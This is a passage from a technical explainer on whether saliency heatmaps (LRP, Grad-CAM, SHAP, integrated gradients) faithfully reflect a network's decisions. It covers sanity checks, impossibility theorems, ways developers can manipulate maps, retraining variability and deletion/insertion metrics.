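The problem does not affect every method called LRP. The basic rule from Bach and colleagues keeps negative contributions, and in ReLU networks without bias terms it gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative relevance mix, also avoided the problem. Methods that use the true gradient, such as integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, avoid it too, as do methods that treat the network as a black box, such as LIME and SHAP.

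A common compromise uses the basic LRP rule for the final layers and a mostly positive rule for the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed these maps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, without highlighting different details. In ResNet-50, the compromise did not solve the problem.

Anyone comparing LRP maps of two networks therefore needs to know which rule produced them. If rounding changes only the last layer, the z⁺ rule could return nearly the same map even when the label changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had stronger evidence for the source tags they found with LRP, because they confirmed the finding by editing the photographs.

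### Does a failed test condemn the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a trained network and a random one can have similar heatmaps because of the images rather than the saliency method. A picture from the handwritten digits dataset contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the label. Highlighting the digit would then be correct for both networks, so the similarity of their maps would not show that the method ignores the network. Photographs with a single object in the centre may have the same effect.

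They describe this as confounding, in which a third factor influences both of the things under study. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers use to compare maps. To separate the effects, they average over several tasks t that could have produced the same image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(t | x)

A saliency method responds to the network if its map for a network trained on a task differs from its map for a random network. The original test used only the natural task, where the two maps may be nearly identical even if the method works well.

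Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which they knew where the evidence was:

- **Half digits:** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a picture was complete.
- **Added shapes:** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs:** They put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the one from a chosen group of five classes determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

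Guided backpropagation passed all three tests. Given the same picture of a digit and a shape, it highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. In the espresso example, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs. These results are example maps, not similarity scores over a whole dataset, so they show that the method's maps can change with the network but not how reliably they do.

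This result does not contradict the finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the last layer, provided the method is sensitive to early layers. The digit and shape networks learned different tasks, so they probably differ in every layer, including the early ones.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly interprets a failed test as showing that the network's design is strong enough to produce plausible maps for a particular combination of method and task, not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

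This defends the method, but it doesn't justify inferring similar decisions from similar maps. If a trained and a random network both highlight the only object in a photograph, the match doesn't show whether they make decisions similarly, whatever the reason for it. Anyone comparing two networks on ordinary photographs has this problem. Yona and Greenfeld's work suggests using images with several candidate cues in different places, an idea that also applies to quantized networks.

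The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three networks that locate objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation produced noisy maps on a randomized EfficientDet-D0, which is the result expected of a method that passes. This is probably because the network has no ReLU units. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLU, so the two methods are the same on this network.

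Randomizing the weights of another detector, Faster R-CNN, covered its maps with a checkerboard pattern. The pattern had nothing to do with the objects, but it raised the SSIM between the trained and the random network's maps. The paper's text reports that all the methods pass on all the detectors, but its captions report that Faster R-CNN fails. The paper also used only 15 images. Still, the checkerboard clearly shows that a similarity score can measure an artifact.

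### Noise can pass, and a good map can fail

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the weight test to rank methods. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on it than the gradient and integrated gradients. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each map rated highest, the maps from guided backpropagation and LRP were substantially better at finding regions that mattered to the network's output.

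Part of the discrepancy comes from the similarity measure. If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of the SSIM formula shrinks to

C₂ / (var(a) + var(b) + C₂)

which is close to zero because C₂ is small. In the weight test, low similarity counts as success, and a method that returned pure noise would get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, which helps them pass. The test can't separate a map that changed because the network changed from one that is simply erratic.

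The other part is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the layers above them, which are randomized. If φ(x) does not depend on the surface of a lake in the image, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake's surface blank both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

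Binder and colleagues also show that strongly active units tend to remain influential when the weights are random. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Under their theorem, if the strong group's total contribution to the next unit is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much or more. The regions that activate the lower layers most will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever the layers above have learned.

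A network may produce similar output even after one of its layers is randomized. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of this network, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because most of the signal had bypassed the random weights.

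Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its predictions and therefore its maps. They recommend using the randomization test to check whether a method's maps respond at all, not to rank the methods whose maps do. Their point about intact lower layers doesn't apply once every weight is random, so a fully random network is still a useful reference for how similar unrelated maps can be, although a method that produces erratic maps would still do well on the test.

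All these randomization experiments used convolutional or simpler networks. Their results may not hold for vision transformers, a newer design that relates all the patches of an image to one another, because the filter argument above relies on convolution.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients leave undetermined

A method's heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still not show how the network would behave if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

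Completeness again fixes the sum of the scores, now with an average over several baseline inputs X:

Σⱼ Mⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

When a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ), linearity requires that feature j get the same score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

Imagine someone who sees only the scores and wants to know whether raising feature j slightly would raise the output or lower it. They need to be right for models that rise and for models that fall. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model of the first kind, and the sensitivity the lowest for any model of the second kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method

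specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½ = 1. The theorem holds for any two behaviours one might want to tell apart, including an output that depends on the feature and one that doesn't.

The proof works because the scores depend on the baseline, which may be far from the input. For example, three models might each have a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Each model follows the rule in the table between 0.9 and 1.1, and a straight line connects its output at the baseline to its output at 0.9.

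| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of the feature | Rule near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | x (rises) |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 − x (falls) |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | x (rises) |

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. P and Q have the same score, but they respond in opposite ways to a small increase in the feature. R behaves exactly like P near the input, yet its feature has a score of zero. Changing the output at the baseline can give the feature any score without changing what the model does near the input.

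Because of linearity, this also holds for models with many features. If a model uses only feature j, that feature gets the same score as in the one-feature problem. The models in the table can therefore be parts of a larger problem, with all the other features at zero.

R shows why a score of zero doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an example of this inference in a 2021 study of cancer trials, where Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule for patients had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

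The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image normally meets the baseline condition for a bright pixel. The set of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions like those in the table, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent. The person reading the scores must know nothing else about the model. If they knew it was linear, for example, the scores would reveal its behaviour exactly.

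The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to quantization. A quantized network's weights are rounded versions of known ones, so the network is not an arbitrary member of a rich class. Knowing this might make similar maps informative about the original and quantized networks, but showing that would require separate evidence.

The theorem also concerns guarantees, and a single counterexample is enough to break a guarantee. To see how often the scores mislead, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the score's sign was opposite to the true direction of change in 25–50% of the models.

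They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For each network they asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying the feature and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about whether heatmaps can show that a network uses a whole region, such as a watermark.

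### Ways to learn more about the model

Under the same theory, some questions have reliable answers. The plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in one feature. Unlike SHAP and integrated gradients, the plain gradient does not depend on a distant baseline.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and one wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing n random values of the feature never raises a false alarm, and finds a real effect with probability

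1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 1% and a change of up to 5%, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs find the effect about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs in the worst case. Answering a more specific question, such as whether blanking out the whole watermark changes the label, takes one run per image.

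Another response is to stop giving each feature its own score. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied how well sums of scores can reproduce a function as one adds features to an empty input. One of their examples has the form

p(x) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃

where each feature is on (1) or off (0). The output is 1 if only the first two or only the last two features are on, and 2 if all three are. No set of three individual scores fits every combination. The best achievable total error is 2, for instance with the scores (0, 1, 0), which wrongly predict 1 when only the second feature is on and 1 instead of 2 when all are on. Two group scores, 1 for the pair {1, 2} and 1 for the pair {2, 3}, fit every combination exactly.

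You et al. prove that suitable groups can do this for any polynomial, with at most one group per term. In their calculations, the smallest possible error for individual scores grew exponentially with the number of features. Group scores can therefore record the kind of interaction that makes AND and OR look alike in an ordinary map. Finding the right groups is difficult because the number of possible groups doubles with each added feature.

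One system learns to select up to 20 overlapping groups of image patches, runs an existing network on each group separately, and adds up the results with learned weights. The group scores are faithful by construction because they sum to the prediction. But they explain this combined model, and the original network may decide differently when given the whole photograph. The scores also don't show what the network does with the patches inside a group.

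## Can the same decisions come with different heatmaps?

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every input and still have very different heatmaps. The probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities and the decision unchanged. If that amount varies with the input, it can still change the heatmap for each class.

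### Adding the same function to every score

An image classifier computes a raw score zᵢ(x) for each class i, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding one function q(x) to every score. This multiplies each exponential by exp(q), which cancels:

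exp(zᵢ + q) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + q) = exp(q) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(q) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Adding q to every score leaves the probabilities, and therefore the labels, unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradient of each score from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇q. Since q is arbitrary, someone could choose it to make the gradient map of a given photograph show anything.

Suppose, for example, that a network has three inputs and two classes, with the scores

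z(cat) = 3x₁ + x₂

z(dog) = x₁ + 2x₂

The network ignores x₃. Adding q = 10x₃ to both scores gives the following results at the input (1, 1, 1):

| | Original network | After adding 10x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for cat and dog | 4 and 3 | 14 and 13 |
| Probability of cat | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient map for cat | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 10) |
| Gradient map for dog | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 10) |
| Gradient of cat score minus dog score | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

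An input that never affects the decision is now the most salient in both maps. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same values as the gradient here. Its map for cat still satisfies completeness, because 3 + 1 + 10 equals the new score of 14.

The last row of the table is unchanged because q cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

(z(cat) + q) − (z(dog) + q) = z(cat) − z(dog)

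The difference also corrects a misleading value in the original map for cat. That map gives x₂ a positive score, but raising x₂ makes the network more likely to answer "dog" because it raises the dog score twice as fast as the cat score.

With many classes, one can explain the logarithm of the probability instead. Its gradient is

∇log p(c) = ∇z(c) − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

The probabilities sum to 1, so adding ∇q to every gradient leaves the result unchanged. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues defined it, also avoids this problem because it explains the class probability.

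Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single class score is meaningless on its own. Yet gradient maps of real networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the scores contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, in addition to the information needed to tell the classes apart. If they are right, the gradient shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of its class.

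To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks with an extra objective that brings the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and explanatory, and moving the implicit model away from the real distribution had the opposite effect. In one case, the extra objective lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%, so that network did not make the same decisions as the original. If the explanation is right, though, two networks that make the same decisions could still have different maps because their implicit models differ.

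Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the construction to VGG19, a network that classifies everyday photographs. Near the end of this network, a pooling layer summarises the image as a small grid. Without retraining the network, they added 10 times the sum of the activations in the grid's top left cell to every class score.

Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores then highlighted the upper left corner of the photograph. For a picture of a football pitch, they did so whether the class being explained was "soccer ball" or "maze". Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas show only a few photographs, but the algebra guarantees that the decisions and the probability maps stay the same for every photograph.

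The highlight's position in the corner is harder to explain. The standard Grad-CAM formula averages gradients over the whole grid, so the added term should raise the weight of every channel about equally, which would distort the map without favouring one corner. The exact position may therefore depend on the software Lerma and Lucas used.

Further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss does not depend on it. Lerma and Lucas point out that anyone with access to a model repository could insert such a term, and that users would struggle to notice it because the outputs stay the same. They also think a similar effect might arise by accident.

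### Shifting the input

Changing how an image is stored as numbers can also change its heatmap. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first uses pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the second uses values from −1 for black to 0 for white. The networks have identical weights, and only the biases in the first layer differ. If the shift is m, the new bias of each unit is

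b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

and the unit receives the same total as before:

wᵀ(x + m) + b₂ = wᵀx + b₁

All later layers then compute the same values, so the two networks give the same output for every digit. Both were 98.3% accurate.

For example, a model that scores two-pixel images as 2x₁ + x₂ gives a score of 2 when the first pixel is white (1) and the second is black (0). Subtracting 1 from each pixel changes them to 0 and −1, and the equivalent model, 2x₁ + x₂ + 3, also gives 2. The gradient is (2, 1) in both cases, but gradient × input changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1), so the only nonzero attribution moves from the white pixel to the black one.

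In the experiments, gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Maps from gradient × input, a basic form of LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed. Zero represents black in the first network and white in the second, so the two integrated gradients maps used different baseline images. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image for both networks, the integrated gradients maps were identical.

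They then added a checkerboard pattern to the images instead of a constant, again adjusting the biases to cancel it. Integrated gradients now gave different maps for the two networks, whether the baseline was black or all zeros. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline would have restored the original map, because the difference between image and baseline would have stayed the same. Anyone comparing two networks with different preprocessing therefore needs to use baselines that represent the same picture, even if their numerical values differ.

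Kindermans and colleagues used a pattern designed for one particular digit to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the heatmaps. A person would notice that a cat doesn't belong in the explanation of a digit, but the researchers warn that a similar distortion could be much harder to notice in audio or language models.

### Training a network to change its maps

A developer can also change the maps directly through training. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three networks trained on everyday photographs and continued to train them with a two-part objective:

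L = L(labels) + λL(maps)

The first part penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises maps that differ from what the developer wants. The weight λ balances the two. In one version, the developer wants the maps to highlight the frame of every photograph. In another, the developer wants to lower the scores of the pixels that scored highest in the original network's map. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM, with success rates measured on 10,000 photographs.

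| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy after training maps to highlight the frame | 71.5% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Share of maps altered successfully | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy after training to hide the top pixels | 72.1% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| Share of maps altered successfully | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Heo and colleagues set their own thresholds for success, so the percentages depend partly on that choice. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images that contained both. With LRP, this succeeded for about 95% of the images on VGG19 but for none on DenseNet121.

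These networks all started with Grad-CAM maps that pass the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues. A saliency method can therefore respond to a network's weights and still be manipulated by changing them.

The altered networks do not make exactly the same decisions as the originals. When accuracy falls from 76.1% to 74.2%, at least 1.9% of the predicted labels must have changed, and the share could be much higher if some changed from wrong to right. Heo and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the predictions agree, so their experiment shows only that the maps can differ when accuracy is similar.

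They checked whether the reasoning had changed along with the maps. For one altered DenseNet121, they removed pixels step by step and recorded the effect on the output. Removing pixels in the order given by the original network's map affected both networks almost identically. Removing them in the order given by the altered network's map had less effect than removing random pixels. The altered network therefore still seems to depend on much the same parts of the image as the original, and its new map is misleading. This is good evidence for that network, but they altered many networks and checked only this one.

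Averaging gradients over several noisy copies of an image made the manipulation harder. Heo and colleagues could get convincing false maps from such a method only by lowering the network's top-5 accuracy by about 10%. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

### Agreement on realistic inputs only

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why networks that make the same decisions can have very different heatmaps. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, most of which look like static. Researchers call the set of realistic inputs the data manifold. Training determines what a network does on the manifold, but it hardly constrains how the output changes when an input moves off it. A gradient map reflects how the output changes in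 all directions, including those that lead off the manifold.

Their example is a bank that decides on loans with a linear model. The inputs are gender (1 for male and −1 for female) and income, and the score is

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), reveals that the model favours men. The bank now adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The gradient for gender, income and taxes becomes

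(0.9, 0.1 + 400, −1,000) = (0.9, 400.1, −1,000)

Gender now looks negligible beside the two financial inputs. For a man with an income of 1, gradient × input changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −400). Both sum to a score of 1, because the two large values in the second set add up to only 0.1.

Changing the applicant's gender from male to female while keeping the same finances still exposes the bias, because the score drops by 1.8 in both models. The changed applicant is realistic, so the added expression is still zero and doesn't change the score.

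The two models give the same output for every input that follows the tax rule, but they are different functions and can differ enormously for unrealistic applicants. If someone with an income of 1 reported taxes of 0.39 instead of 0.40, the second model's score would rise by 10, enough to approve almost anyone.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version for several gradient-based methods. Suppose that the data vary in d independent directions and each input has D values. Given any network and any target map, there is a second network that has the same output on the whole manifold and whose map is close to the target:

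mean squared error ≤ d / D

This assumes that map values are scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, D is 150,528. If such photographs varied in 1,500 independent ways, the error would be at most about 0.01.

The theorem guarantees that the second network exists, but not that anyone can find it. Anders and colleagues trained networks to keep the original outputs while producing maps shaped like the number 42. On three datasets of small images, the new maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 with the target. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the output probabilities stayed close to the originals. A single altered network produced false maps with the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients methods.

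Their proposed remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the manifold. In the loan example, this projection gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, so gender is again the most important input. For photographs, nobody knows the exact shape of the manifold, so software has to estimate it. The estimate for one of the datasets took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

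### Retraining the same network

Heatmaps can differ even when nobody has tampered with a network. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so training the same design twice produces two different networks. If the data leave some directions undetermined, this randomness may set them differently in each network. The networks may also learn to use different cues.

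Researchers describe this variety with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains all the models that perform about equally well. If L(f) is the error of model f, L\* is the lowest error of any model under consideration and ε is a tolerance, the set is

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L\* + ε}

For example, if the best model is 87% accurate and ε is 0.01, every model with an accuracy of at least 86% belongs to the set.

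Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied such sets by training networks in pools of 100. Within each pool, they varied either one source of randomness (the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training) or all three. They repeated this for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes before each update), training 8,000 networks in 80 pools.

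They first measured ambiguity, the share of test inputs that at least two models in the Rashomon set label differently. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, ambiguity reached about 50%, although accuracy in each pool typically varied by less than half a percentage point around an average of 86–87%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, ambiguity was typically below 20%.

Ambiguity overstates how often any two networks disagree, because an input counts as ambiguous if even one model out of 100 gives it a different label. Two networks that are each 86.5% accurate can disagree on at most 27% of inputs. Still, an ambiguity of 50% means that for half of the test images, the label can depend on which of the equally good networks someone uses.

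Apicella and colleagues compared maps only between networks that gave an input the same label, so both maps had the same target class. They computed the maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes. They then took the highest-scoring k% of features in each map and calculated the share that appeared in both. The chance level for this share is k%, which is higher than for IoU.

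The results depended on what had varied during training:

| What varied | Prediction agreement on tables of data | Map agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Lower | Lower |
| Data order | Higher | Higher |
| Dropout | Higher | Higher |
| All three | Lower, close to initial weights alone | Lower |

The differences in map agreement were clearer on tables of data than on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that image networks may learn similar visual features whatever their initial weights. But they used one network design for tables and another for images, so they could not separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

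Requiring the networks to be closer in accuracy hardly improved map agreement. On images, agreement was nearly the same whether the tolerance ε was 0.1 or 3 percentage points. An engineer who retrains a network until its accuracy almost exactly matches the old one's should therefore not expect the maps to match any better than they would with a looser tolerance.

The size of the Rashomon set was also a poor predictor of how much its members disagreed. On tabular data, varying only the initial weights often produced the smallest sets, because accuracy varied more between networks, but the networks in these sets disagreed the most about individual inputs.

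Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, had earlier reached a more dramatic result with a different measure. They retrained networks with other random seeds, data orders or dropout rates, and computed SHAP and integrated gradients maps. For each pair of networks, they then trained a simple classifier to tell which network a map came from. If the classifier's accuracy is A, the consistency of the pair is

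C = 1 − 2|A − 0.5|

If the maps are identical, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy (A) is 0.5 and consistency (C) is 1. If it can always tell the maps apart, C is 0. Consistency averaged about 33% for neural networks, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older type of model.

In one test, Watson and colleagues trained four networks from different random seeds to classify handwritten digits. Networks of this design averaged about 99.2% accuracy, which hardly varied between seeds. The simple classifier identified which network a map came from in 97–98% of cases, so consistency was only about 5%.

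Maps with a consistency of 5% can still look alike. Suppose that one network's maps are always zero at a corner pixel, and the other's are identical except for a small positive value there. A classifier could tell from that pixel which network produced each map, so consistency would be 0, even though the maps would correlate almost perfectly. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because it detects small changes. It shows that retraining changes the maps in a recognisable way, but not how large the change is or whether it matters to the decision.

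Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so the order of the data hardly affects the result. The support vector machines' high consistency suggests that the variation in the neural networks' maps comes mostly from the networks rather than from random noise in the attribution methods.

Work on a single network suggests why retraining might alter gradient maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice and obtained very different maps, while the network's label stayed the same. They point out that a deep network divides the space of possible images into many regions, and that the gradient can change direction abruptly at the borders between them. A tiny change to an image can move it across a border. Retraining moves the borders rather than the image, which could have the same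 effect.

### One changed map, two possible causes

Different maps from two retrained networks may mean that the networks use different evidence, or only that something irrelevant to the decision has changed. The earlier car classifier example shows why the maps alone can't tell us which. Let b be 1 if a photograph contains a car body and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if it contains a highway and 0 otherwise. Every car in the data is on a highway and every highway has a car on it, so b and h are always equal. The table compares three models.

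| | Body model | Highway model | Shifted body model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "car" | 2b | 2h | 2b + 10h |
| Score for "no car" | 1 | 1 | 1 + 10h |
| Gradient map for "car", as (b, h) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 10) |
| Label for a car on a highway | car | car | car |
| Label for a photograph with neither | no car | no car | no car |
| Label for a car in a garage | car | no car | car |

The three models give the same label to every photograph in the data. The highway is the most important feature in the maps of the highway model and the shifted body model, but not in those of the body model. Only the highway model depends on the highway. The shifted body model uses the softmax construction again, with 10h added to both scores, and would recognise a car anywhere.

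Subtracting the score for "no car" from the score for "car" before computing the map separates these cases. The result is (2, 0) for the body model and its shifted version, and (0, 2) for the highway model. Two networks with different difference maps are different functions, but the difference may still concern only inputs that never occur. In fact, one can write the highway model's score for "car" as

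2h = 2b + 2(h − b)

The term in brackets is zero throughout the data, just as 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every loan applicant. Switching from the car to the highway is mathematically the same kind of change as the bank's manipulation. The two cases differ because the tax rule in the example has no exceptions, whereas a car can be in a garage instead of on a highway. Whether a new map reflects a change in reasoning that matters therefore depends on which inputs the model could receive, and neither the map nor the test data contain that information.

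Apicella and colleagues therefore treat low map agreement as evidence that networks associate a label with different features, but not as proof that the networks work differently inside. Their occlusion maps are somewhat stronger evidence than their gradient maps, because occlusion measures what the network does when part of the input is missing. But a photograph with a covered patch may be unrealistic, and networks could respond differently to the patch while treating ordinary photographs alike. All four methods showed similar trends, so the trends are less likely to come only from the abrupt changes in gradients that Ghorbani and colleagues describe.

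The disagreements over labels are more direct evidence, because two retrained networks that label the same photograph differently must respond differently to at least some realistic inputs. They may still use the same evidence for the photographs on which they agree. To find out, someone would have to change the suspected cue in those photographs, for example by replacing the highway with a garage, and see whether both networks still labeled them "car".

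## What does explanation fidelity measure, and why can it part from accuracy?

Researchers use "fidelity" for at least three quantities. Faithfulness is how well a map identifies the parts of the input that drive the model's output. Fidelity to the original is how closely a compressed model's map resembles the map of the model before compression. Surrogate fidelity is how well a simple stand-in, such as LIME's linear fit, reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. An explanation can score high on any one of these and low on the other two. Accuracy doesn't determine any of them, because it only measures how often a model's predicted labels are correct.

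Suppose every bird photograph in a dataset shows a head, a wing and a branch, and no other photograph shows any of them. A large network gives "bird" a score of 1 if the head is visible and 0 otherwise. A compressed network does the same with the branch. Both are 100% accurate. The table lists four possible maps for the compressed network. The surrogate fidelity test runs each map as a linear model on altered copies of a photograph. The wing and the branch are close together, so each copy either hides both or shows both.

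| Map (head, wing, branch) | Identifies what the compressed network uses | Matches the large network's map | Reproduces the compressed network's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| (0, 1, 0) | No | No | Yes |
| (0, 0, 5) | Yes | No | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | Yes | No | Yes |

The map (0, 1, 0) highlights the wing, which the network ignores, but it predicts every score correctly because the wing is visible whenever the branch is. The map (0, 0, 5) highlights the correct patch but predicts a score of 5 instead of 1. The compressed network's accuracy is the same in every row. If half the labels in the test set turned out to be wrong, its accuracy would change without affecting the table.

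The model being explained can also cause low surrogate fidelity. No linear model reproduces AND, so even the best linear explanation of a model that computes AND makes errors. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a test that turns explanations into predictors, runs them on new data and separately estimates the best performance any additive explanation could achieve. The test's rankings of four explanation methods had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the rankings from one common faithfulness metric and 0.43 with those from another.

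### Deletion and insertion

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Most metrics therefore remove pixels and record the effect on the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the two most popular ones, deletion and insertion, in 2018. The deletion score takes five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the map, highest first.
2. Replace the first batch with a fill-in value, such as black.
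3. Run the network and record its confidence in the original label.
4. Repeat with the next batch until none of the original pixels remain.
5. Plot confidence against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

If sₖ is the confidence after k of d batches, the area is

(1/d) Σₖ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)/2

A low deletion score is good, because removing the pixels that matter most should make confidence fall early. Insertion starts from a fully altered image, usually a blurred copy of the photograph, and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

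A hypothetical network calculates its confidence in "bird" by adding 0.6 for a visible head, 0.3 for the wing and 0.1 for the branch. The table compares a saliency map that ranks these features in that order with one that ranks them in reverse.

| | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, head first | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Deletion, branch first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |
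| Insertion, head first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Insertion, branch first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Here the two scores always sum to 1, so either one is enough. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove that this holds for every network if both scores use the same fill-in, but their deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so it passes through the same images as insertion in reverse. With the usual order, the scores can carry different information. For AND, removing either feature takes the output to 0, and restoring only one leaves it there, so deletion and insertion both give 0.25. For OR, both give 0.75.

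The AND and OR scores also show why one can't directly compare deletion scores between two networks. The two features are interchangeable, so no ranking could improve on these scores. Yet OR's deletion score is three times as high as AND's, which would make its explanation look much worse. If a compressed network has a higher deletion score than the original, its maps may be less faithful, or it may have more redundant evidence available.

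### Strange images and fill-in values

Removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on. A thousand black dots on a photograph may lower the network's confidence because the image is unusual, regardless of what the dots cover. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) notes that even random pixel removal changes the network's predictions.

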